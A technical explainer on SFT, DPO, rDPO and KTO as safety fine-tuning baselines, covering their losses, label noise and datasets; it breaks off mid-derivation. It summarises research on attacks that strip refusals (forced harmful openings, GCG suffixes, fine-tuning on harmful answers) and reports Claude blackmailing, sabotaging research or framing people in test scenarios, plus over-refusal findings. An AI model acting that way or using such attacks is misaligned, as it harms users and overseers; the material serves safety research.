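# SFT, DPO, rDPO and KTO as Safety Fine-Tuning Baselines: How They Handle Paired and Noisy Preference Data

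## Safety fine-tuning and the three forms of training data

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that makes a language model less likely to help with harmful requests. Four methods appear often in the research literature, usually as baselines for new methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a safe response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Robust DPO (rDPO) does the same but corrects for an assumed share of mislabeled pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the model on single responses, each labeled good or bad.

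A model can usually follow instructions before safety fine-tuning begins. Its developers have trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then on instructions with suitable responses. Often they have also trained it to refuse some requests, but its refusals can be inconsistent. Safety fine-tuning is meant to lower the attack success rate. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this rate as the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful, nonsensical or irrelevant response. They gave Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and the rate was 2.5% in English and 69.5% in Swahili.

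In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe such training as selecting the desired responses from a model's much wider knowledge and abilities. The model should still know about a common misconception, for instance, but should not repeat it as true. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Scoring models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model that has learned only to avoid harm may start to refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

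### One prompt, three records

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example in its annotator guidelines. A user asks what they could steal from a convenience store without the staff noticing. The unsafe response suggests snacks, drinks and other small items, and advises hiding them in clothing. Suppose a second response declines, points out that shoplifting is a crime, and mentions a food bank in case the user is short of money. A developer can store the prompt and these two responses in three ways.

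| Form | Record for the shoplifting prompt | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to copy | The prompt and the safe response | SFT |
| Preference pair | The prompt, the safe response as "chosen" and the unsafe one as "rejected" | DPO, rDPO |
| Binary labels | Two separate records: the prompt with the safe response, marked desirable, and the prompt with the unsafe response, marked undesirable | KTO |

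The three forms can be converted into one another only in some directions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, maintains a widely used training library called TRL. The library's guide, *Dataset formats and types*, includes code that turns a preference pair into either of the other forms. The code drops the rejected response to leave a response to copy, or splits the pair in two to get binary labels. The guide has no conversion in the opposite direction, since a thumbs-down on one response does not supply a better response to the same prompt.

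That asymmetry is a large part of the case for KTO. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that marks of approval or disapproval are more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. When they start from comparisons, they split *n* pairs into 2*n* examples.

Each conversion loses information. SFT on the shoplifting record trains the model only on the safe response, so the model gets no direct signal against the unsafe one. Splitting the pair keeps both responses but drops the comparison. It also assumes that one response is good and the other bad, although the annotator judged only that one was better than the other. This assumption is harmless for the shoplifting pair because it is true in that case.

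### Probabilities, preferences and implicit rewards

The model being trained is called the policy model, written π_θ, where θ denotes its trainable weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for selecting actions; here the actions are tokens. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO, rDPO and KTO measure the policy model's changes against the reference model, but plain SFT does not need one.

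A language model writes a response one token at a time and assigns each token a probability, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these numbers, which is minuscule for anything longer than a few words. Researchers therefore add up logarithms. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability is

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

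The implicit reward of a response is the log of how much more probable the policy model makes it than the reference model does:

log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The implicit reward starts at zero for every response, because the trained model and the reference model start out identical. It rises when training makes a response more probable and falls when training makes it less probable. Because it measures the change in probability, a response can have a high implicit reward even if the model hardly ever gives it.

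The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models is the average of the same log-ratio over responses that the policy model generates. It is zero when the models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. An older and more laborious method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses it as a penalty. Developers fit a separate reward model to human preferences, then train the policy model to score highly on it, minus β times the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring responses. β controls how far the policy model can drift, and DPO uses the same setting.

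Two more pieces connect rewards to human choices. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) about 0.12. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that people choose between two responses with probability

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

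A paired comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves that difference unchanged, so a comparison does not measure how good either response is in absolute terms.

Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit. Say the reference model gives the safe shoplifting response a log-probability of −42 and the unsafe one −40, which makes the unsafe one about seven times as likely. After training, the policy model gives them −39 and −45. The implicit rewards are +3 and −5, and the safe response is now about 400 times as likely as the other. The margin of a pair is β times the gap between its two implicit rewards. With β at 0.1, the margin here is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Putting the margin in the place of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(0.8), or about 0.69, as the probability that a person would prefer the safe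 response. Before training the margin was zero and the probability 0.5. (Rafailov and colleagues multiply by β before they call the quantity a reward, as do the training logs that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* produces. The margin comes out the same.)

### What Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF record

Much of the research on these methods draws on two public datasets, and they record different things.

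Bai and colleagues built the Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset from conversations between crowdworkers and a language model, with two candidate responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part, workers picked the more helpful response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, and picked the more *harmful* response, which becomes the rejected one in a safety pair. Each conversation continued from the worker's pick, so red-teaming dialogues tend to get worse as they go on. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour. Most of their experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones.

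A label in Anthropic HH compares two responses without marking either as safe or unsafe in itself. Workers could say how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. They largely let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

PKU-SafeRLHF, which Ji and colleagues built at Peking University, includes safety labels for individual responses. It covers 44,600 prompts and 265,000 prompt-response combinations. Annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4, first judged each response on its own, marking it safe only if it raised no concern in any of 19 harm categories and grading unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe. They then compared two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also gave some pairs a single overall ranking that trades off the two.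 A developer can take all three data forms directly from these annotations: safe responses to copy, pairs from the harmlessness ranking, and binary labels from the safety judgments.

Two cases from the dataset show why the separate marks matter. In one, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to route the money through an intermediary, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The annotators marked the first unsafe and the second safe, and ranked the second higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In the other case, a user wants to break into a government database, and both responses recommend deceptive emails with malicious software. The annotators marked both responses as unsafe and severe, but still ranked one as more helpful and the other as more harmless. A developer who builds pairs from the harmlessness ranking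 therefore gets hacking advice as the "chosen" response.

Such pairs are common. Qin and colleagues found that 2,752 of the 7,495 distinct prompts in the dataset's test portion (37%) had only unsafe responses, all of at least moderate severity.

### Kinds of label noise

Label noise means labels that differ from the judgement a dataset's makers wanted to record. It includes several kinds of error, and a method that corrects one kind may not help with another.

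The simplest fault is a random flip. An annotator clicks the wrong button, or a script swaps two columns, and the shoplifting tips end up as the chosen response. The usual mathematical treatment assumes that every pair has the same probability of being flipped, the flip rate ε, whatever its content. rDPO makes the same assumption. In Hugging Face's implementation, the user supplies a single flip probability, which must be below 0.5 because at 0.5 the labels would be random. If a developer later splits a flipped pair for KTO, both of the resulting binary labels are wrong.

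Other errors depend on the prompt or the annotator. Ji and colleagues report that manual annotations were inconsistent even after extensive training, so they brought in GPT-4. Their guidelines classify a response as unsafe if it lists swear words at the user's request. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with such responses will mark them safe every time, so collecting more labels from that annotator won't average out the error. A single flip rate hides these differences, since an overall rate of 10% could combine 2% on requests for bomb recipes with 40% on requests for profanity.

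When two responses are nearly tied, a label that favors the worse one may not be a mistake. Suppose both responses to the shoplifting prompt are refusals, one curt and one with a sentence of explanation. If their hidden rewards differ by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the better one only 55% of the time. The other 45% of labels look like flips, but the model already accounts for them. Dataset builders try to exclude the closest cases. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences, and Ji and colleagues told annotators to treat almost identical responses as unmarkable. Annotators still had to rank two responses of equal severity unless their content was very similar.

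Pairs in which both responses are unsafe fit the definition of noise least well, because the annotator may have ranked them correctly. If both responses give hacking advice, SFT on the chosen one teaches the model to give such advice, and splitting the pair for KTO marks that advice as desirable. DPO trains the model to prefer the less bad response but gives it no example of a refusal. A correction for flipped labels cannot help when the ranking is correct. The safety marks in PKU-SafeRLHF let a developer find and remove these pairs, but Anthropic HH has no such marks.

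### Why papers use the four methods as baselines

These four methods are common baselines largely because they are convenient. All four train on a fixed dataset, with no separate reward model and no need to generate new responses during training. TRL has trainers for SFT, DPO and KTO, and its DPO trainer can run rDPO with a change to the loss setting. Researchers can therefore run all four on the same machines and prompts as a new method. The four also cover the available kinds of supervision. SFT imitates example responses, DPO and rDPO learn from comparisons between responses, and KTO learns from labels that mark individual responses as good or bad.

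Qin and colleagues, who propose a method that needs no response data, compare these baselines in the usual way. They had GPT-4o write one safe and one unsafe response to each training prompt, then trained DPO, rDPO and KTO on the pairs and SFT on the safe responses alone. They searched the same range of batch sizes and learning rates for every method. This is a fair way to compare loss functions, but it makes little use of the special features of rDPO and KTO. Because GPT-4o was told whether to write a safe or an unsafe response, the labels should contain few flips for rDPO to correct. KTO doesn't need pairs, but Qin and colleagues list it among the methods that do and put its data cost at $1,200, the same as for DPO, compared with $650 for SFT.

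## Supervised fine-tuning on safe responses

SFT trains the policy model to predict a safe response one token at a time. The task is the same as in pretraining, but the text is a small set of responses that a developer has picked. For a prompt x and a target response y, the loss is

L_SFT(θ) = −log π_θ(y | x) = −log π_θ(y₁ | x) − log π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

This is the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood, and training lowers its average over all the records. It reaches zero only when the model gives the target a probability of 1. The model reads the prompt, but prompt tokens usually don't count toward the loss. The training code in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), for example, masks them and averages the loss over the answer tokens. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), divides each response's loss by its own length. The choice can matter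 for safety data because refusals tend to be short. A 400-token answer weighs twenty times as much as a 20-token refusal if every token counts equally, but the same if each response's loss is divided by its length.

The gradient shows what each update does. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities p that sum to 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, write the gradient at a single position as

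∂L/∂z_i = p_i − 1 for the target token
∂L/∂z_i = p_i for every other token

Training moves the scores against this gradient. It raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The factor 1 − p is 0.1 for a target token at probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one at 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on whether the target response is good, so the same update rule applies to a careful refusal and a bomb recipe mislabeled as safe.

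### What SFT loses from a preference pair

The loss has no term for a rejected response, so SFT on the shoplifting refusal affects the unsafe tips only indirectly. The tips lose some probability where the two responses first differ. If the refusal opens with "I" and the tips with "Sure", raising the probability of "I" lowers that of "Sure". But it also lowers the probability of refusals that open with any other word. Because the two responses share a topic, a format and many words, training on the refusal can also make the tips more probable.

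In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic HH. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones. Part of the rise probably came from a raw pretrained model learning what a dialogue looks like, so a model that already produces fluent dialogue might show less of it.

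Rafailov and colleagues tested whether using the rejected responses, which SFT discards, improves a model, though they used summaries of Reddit posts rather than safety data. Further training on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve a model that had already had SFT. DPO, starting from the same model, produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones about 61% of the time.

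A chosen response can also be a bad target for SFT. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it classed 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. Qin and colleagues found only unsafe responses for a much smaller share, 37% of test prompts, so the result depends on the judge and on what is counted. Both figures are high enough that the chosen responses need to be checked before they are used for SFT.

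*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) adds a loss that ordinary SFT lacks, which pushes the model's predictions away from a small set of unsafe responses. Ordinary SFT continues on unrelated instructions. Harmfulness scores fell sharply on four test sets, although the training data contained no safe responses to harmful prompts.

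### What wrong targets do

Suppose a dataset contains many requests for shoplifting tips, and 20% of the targets comply. Let p be the probability that the model complies. If every response is simply safe or unsafe, the average loss is

−0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.2/p = 0.8/(1 − p), so p = 0.2, and the best possible fit complies with one request in five. A model that never complied would have an infinite loss because it would give the unsafe targets a probability of zero. More data with the same share of errors would only bring the model's compliance rate closer to 20%. Likewise, in Rafailov and colleagues' example, a model that imitated people well would assert the misconception half the time, because half of people believe it.

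The 20% figure assumes that the model can't distinguish the mislabeled prompts from the rest. If annotators err only on requests for profanity, the model can learn to comply with all of those and refuse everything else. The figure also assumes that responses are sampled from the model's probabilities. Many evaluations instead use temperature 0, where the model always outputs the most probable next token. If a large majority of the training targets are refusals, the model will then usually refuse every time, but it can still comply if the refusals vary in how they begin. For example, if the safe targets open in five equally common ways (16% each) and the unsafe ones all open with "Sure" (20%), the most probable first token is "Sure".

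In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of wrong targets directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct, and tested it at temperature 0. Quality did not vary linearly with the share of correct answers. In finance, health and law, it rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then leveled off, though Ouyang and colleagues put the threshold for reliable behavior at 50%. A simple majority rule would not predict a jump below 50%, but GPT-4o could already answer nearly all the test questions before fine-tuning, and a single pass through the data probably did not overwrite that knowledge. The study can't settle how much noise SFT tolerates, because Ouyang and colleagues call the effect of 10–25% wrong answers insignificant in one place and dramatic in another.

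Label errors affect a ranking loss differently. Suppose annotators compare the same safe and unsafe response many times and get the label backwards 20% of the time. A loss built on the Bradley-Terry formula is lowest where σ(margin) = 0.8, at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. Without errors the margin would keep growing. With any flip rate below 50%, it stops growing but stays positive, so the safe response still ranks first. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means that the odds of the safe response over the unsafe one are about a million times what they were in the reference model. This is an ideal case, since most datasets have a single label per pair and a model can memorize individual mistakes.

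Wrong targets do the most damage to a model that is already safe. Such a model gives the opening of a compliant response a tiny probability, so an unsafe target produces nearly the maximum gradient. Wang and colleagues point out that cross-entropy can't distinguish an improbable target that the model needs to learn from one that is wrong.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in which every target was unsafe. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens, where the original model would have refused. They then tried a modified loss that shrinks each token's gradient as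 the token's probability rises above the original model's, with the tightest limits on the first five tokens. This reduced the attack's success rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary SFT.

### How much safety data a model needs

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that training on a few hundred safe responses could make a model less harmful. They used LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, open models without deliberate safety training. They took 2,000 questions that people had used to provoke a language model, and had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as instructions and supply safe responses, mostly refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores from a model trained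 on human ratings fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

More refusals also brought over-refusal. With 2,000 safety examples, the model treated as dangerous more than half of 50 harmless prompts that only resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. That would be consistent with the loss, because if every prompt with the word "kill" has a refusal as its target, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing whenever the word appears. Lu and colleagues, however, trained models without any safe responses to harmful prompts and report that over-refusal has some cause other than refusals in the training data.

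The wording of the training prompts also mattered. Models trained on questions (such as "How do I break into a house?") complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on instructions (such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house").

Bianchi and colleagues created new responses because they considered Anthropic HH unsuitable for imitation. In one of its dialogues, a person asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing such things. An answer like that might be the preferred one in a pair, but fine-tuning on it teaches a model to be evasive. MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included Anthropic HH, often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand the question.

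### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, not attacks designed to get around refusals. Qi and colleagues found that safety training can look much more effective on direct requests than under such attacks. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the versions their developers had safety-trained. On harmful answers, the two versions of each model differed mainly in their predictions for the first few tokens. The safety-trained Llama began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

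Much of the safety of a fine-tuned model comes from the refusal phrases that open its responses. The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because pretraining had already taught the model how such a sentence normally continues. When they forced the safety-trained Llama to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens the rate rose to 57.0%.

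The usual SFT data help to explain this. If h is a harmful response, its probability is

π_θ(h | x) = π_θ(h₁ | x) × π_θ(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful response very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The model can then still continue the response if that token is already in place. Ordinary training targets refuse from the first word, so they don't show what should follow a harmful start. People don't naturally write examples that begin a bomb recipe and then stop to refuse.

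Qi and colleagues built such examples from 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama to give the refusal, which half the time followed up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The loss covered only the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five forced tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. GCG, an automated search for text that defeats refusals when added to a prompt, still succeeded 19.0% of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6%.

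We can't attribute the shallow refusals to SFT alone, because Llama-2-7B-Chat had also been through RLHF. But the repair used only the SFT loss, so cross-entropy can teach a model to recover from a bad start if the target responses contain examples of recovery.

### Targets that explain the reasons

Even faultless target responses can teach a model surprisingly little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it worked as an autonomous agent and could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had not misbehaved, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%.

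The researchers then added text to Claude's instructions for writing the target responses, for example about acting openly and within society's rules, and deleted this text before training. The behavior in the transcripts was as good as before, but the responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

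A different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude has nothing to gain from misconduct. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on scenarios close to the test. Response quality was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

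Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. Their comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, since extra instructions and rewriting may also change a response's tone, detail and judgment. They also measured an agent's own misconduct rather than its compliance with harmful requests, so the percentages are weak evidence about attack success rates. Still, the 15% and 3% results came from training with the same loss and the same kind of scenario, so a researcher who uses short, uniform refusals as targets may be testing a weak version of SFT.

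### SFT as the first stage of preference training

SFT is also the usual preparation for DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the SFT model serves both as the starting point for the policy model and, in frozen form, as the reference model. If a preference dataset comes without a suitable SFT model, they make one by training on the chosen responses. They did this for Anthropic HH with Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model. The purpose is to bring the reference model closer to the unavailable model that wrote the responses. (Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO can sometimes skip this stage.)

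This arrangement lets errors pass from one stage to the next. If SFT leaves a model complying with 20% of some type of harmful request, the policy model and the reference model both start with that behavior, and DPO then has to correct it. If both stages use the same dataset, a flipped pair gives SFT an unsafe target and DPO a reversed comparison.

Developers also use SFT before reinforcement learning, but too much SFT can make the later training less effective. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) starts with SFT based on 1,000 harmful prompts, using a low learning rate and few passes through the data. Stopping early keeps the model's responses varied, which leaves more behaviors for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

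When a paper compares "SFT" with "DPO", the DPO model has often had SFT as well. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, tested DPO with and without SFT first, using OPT-350M and Anthropic HH. A reward model rated 48% of responses harmless after SFT, 36% after DPO alone and 44% after SFT followed by DPO. The corresponding figures for helpfulness were 56%, 46% and 66%. These results suggest that DPO without SFT first can be an unfairly weak baseline, but the evidence is weak because each figure is based on 50 prompts, and SFT had two passes through the data while DPO had one.

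## How DPO learns from the difference between two responses

SFT uses only the safe response in a preference pair. DPO uses both, and its loss depends on how much training has changed the probability of one relative to the other. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective, which favors high-reward responses and penalizes drift from the reference model. The derivation shows why DPO needs pairs and what its loss does not control.

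### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward of a response and E is the average over responses that π generates. The KL divergence is an average over the same responses, so the two terms combine into one:

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β gives a quantity to minimize instead:

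E[log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(r/β). The resulting products don't sum to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), makes them so:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two models are identical. The best model is therefore π*, which reweights the reference model's responses by exp(r/β).

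Suppose the reference model gives only two responses to the shoplifting prompt, a refusal with probability 0.3 and the tips with probability 0.7. The refusal has a reward of 1 and the tips have a reward of 0. With β at 0.5, the refusal's weight is 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 and the tips' weight is 0.7. Their sum, Z, is 2.92, so the best model refuses 76% of the time. With β at 0.1, it refuses 99.99% of the time.

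A real language model has far more than two responses, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ responses of exactly 20 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum directly. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by using the formula for π* in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

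This is β times the implicit reward, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. When one reward is subtracted from the other, the Z(x) terms cancel:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log (π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log (π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))

The right-hand side is the margin. Replacing π* with the policy model π_θ and maximizing the probability of the observed labels gives the DPO loss for a pair with margin m:

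L_DPO(θ) = −log σ(m)

The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, because every margin is zero before training. In the earlier example with invented log-probabilities, the shoplifting pair reached a margin of 0.8, which lowers its loss to 0.37.

### Why the two responses need the same prompt

The β log Z(x) terms cancel only because both responses answer the same prompt. If a developer compared a good answer to one prompt with a bad answer to another, β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain. With a single response there is nothing to subtract, so β log Z(x) remains. In a dialogue, the prompt includes all the earlier turns, so both responses must share those turns.

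DPO doesn't learn the absolute reward of a response, but in theory it doesn't need to. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the best model unchanged, because this multiplies every response's weight and the normalizing constant Z by the same factor, which cancels.

Other methods deal with Z(x) differently. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces a response's reward with its rank among the reference model's own responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. These ranks are evenly distributed for every prompt, so Z(x) has a known value and the method can learn from one response at a time. But it needs a numerical reward, which a thumbs-up doesn't provide. KTO uses a reference point instead.

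Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on generating positive movie reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward for a given KL divergence than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO could use the true reward. On Anthropic HH, DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tested whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen ones. But they asked GPT-4 which response was more *helpful*, so this result is little evidence that DPO makes a model safer.

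### The gradient and flipped labels

The reference model is frozen, so only the policy model's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−m) [∇log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻ | x)]

The bracket contains an SFT update toward the chosen response and an equally weighted one away from the rejected response. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 0 as the margin m grows large and positive, and approaches 1 as m grows large and negative. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model does not already rank as labeled.

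Rafailov and colleagues found that some weighting like this was necessary. They tried a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. When the resulting model summarized Reddit posts, its summaries soon turned into the word "when" repeated.

The same weight gives a wrong label the most influence once the model has learned the right order. Suppose the model has learned from many correctly labeled pairs to prefer refusals over shoplifting tips, with a margin of 4 for one such pair. If an annotator has flipped that pair's label, the margin in the loss is −4 and the weight is 0.98. The update then pushes the refusal's probability down and the tips' probability up with nearly the maximum force. Early in training, when the model had no preference, the same mistake had a weight of only 0.5. *ROPO*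 (2024) makes this point about DPO, and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also notes that the weight amplifies the gradient from mismatched pairs.

If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the opposing pushes from correct and flipped labels cancel when the margin reaches log((1 − ε)/ε). For a 20% flip rate, this gives the earlier limit of log 4.

Like cross-entropy in SFT, the weight can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model hasn't learned yet. Ignoring pairs with negative margins would remove many mistakes from the data, but also many of the examples that an unsafe model most needs.

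### Margins without a limit

When every label for a pair agrees, DPO always pushes the margin m in the same direction. The loss −log σ(m) falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling toward zero without reaching it, so no finite margin minimizes the loss.

β is supposed to keep the policy model close to the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that it fails to do this when one response always wins. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy model gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

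Such pairs are normal because most datasets have one label per pair. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. With a single label, the preference in the data will always look unanimous, and even three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this problem affects standard RLHF less because its separate reward model usually underfits the data, which keeps rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model. Developers stop training after a few passes, which keeps margins finite, but the drift then depends partly on when they stop.

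Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. If d is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the loss is

L_IPO = (d − 1/(2β))²

IPO's loss is lowest at d = 1/(2β), which is a margin of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the target for d is 5. The shoplifting pair in the earlier example had a gap of 8, so IPO would narrow the gap while DPO would keep widening it. IPO's best margin also stays finite when labels conflict. With a flip rate of ε, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5 − ε, or 0.3 when 20% of the labels are wrong.

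In a toy problem with three possible actions and no language model, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recorded one comparison for each pair of actions. The policy trained with DPO ended up always choosing the action that had won both its comparisons, at every regularization strength they tried. The policy trained with IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularization was strong.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO's fixed target for strengthening the training signal on nearly tied pairs and weakening it on clear-cut ones. In safety data, IPO trains the model toward the same separation between two polite refusals as between a refusal and bomb-making instructions.

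### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so both rewards can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the loss. In the shoplifting example, training moved the safe response's log-probability from −42 to −39 and the unsafe one's from −40 to −45. If it had moved them to −50 and −56 instead, the implicit rewards would be −8 and −16, but the gap would still be 8 and the loss would be the same. The safe response would then be about 3,000 times less probable than before training, and the lost probability would have gone to responses outside the pair.

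This happens often. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M, a small open model, moved from SFT to DPO on Anthropic HH, a standard dataset, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses could both fall while the gap between them widened. The decline can also persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first pass through the data became even less probable in each of the next three. An alternative loss that pulls a response back more strongly as its probability falls cut this figure to 4.21%.

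It may seem odd that an update toward the chosen response can make it less probable. The reason is that the update away from the rejected response changes the same weights. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of gradient descent on one pair moves the weights in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, which changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

g⁺ · (g⁺ − g⁻) = ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

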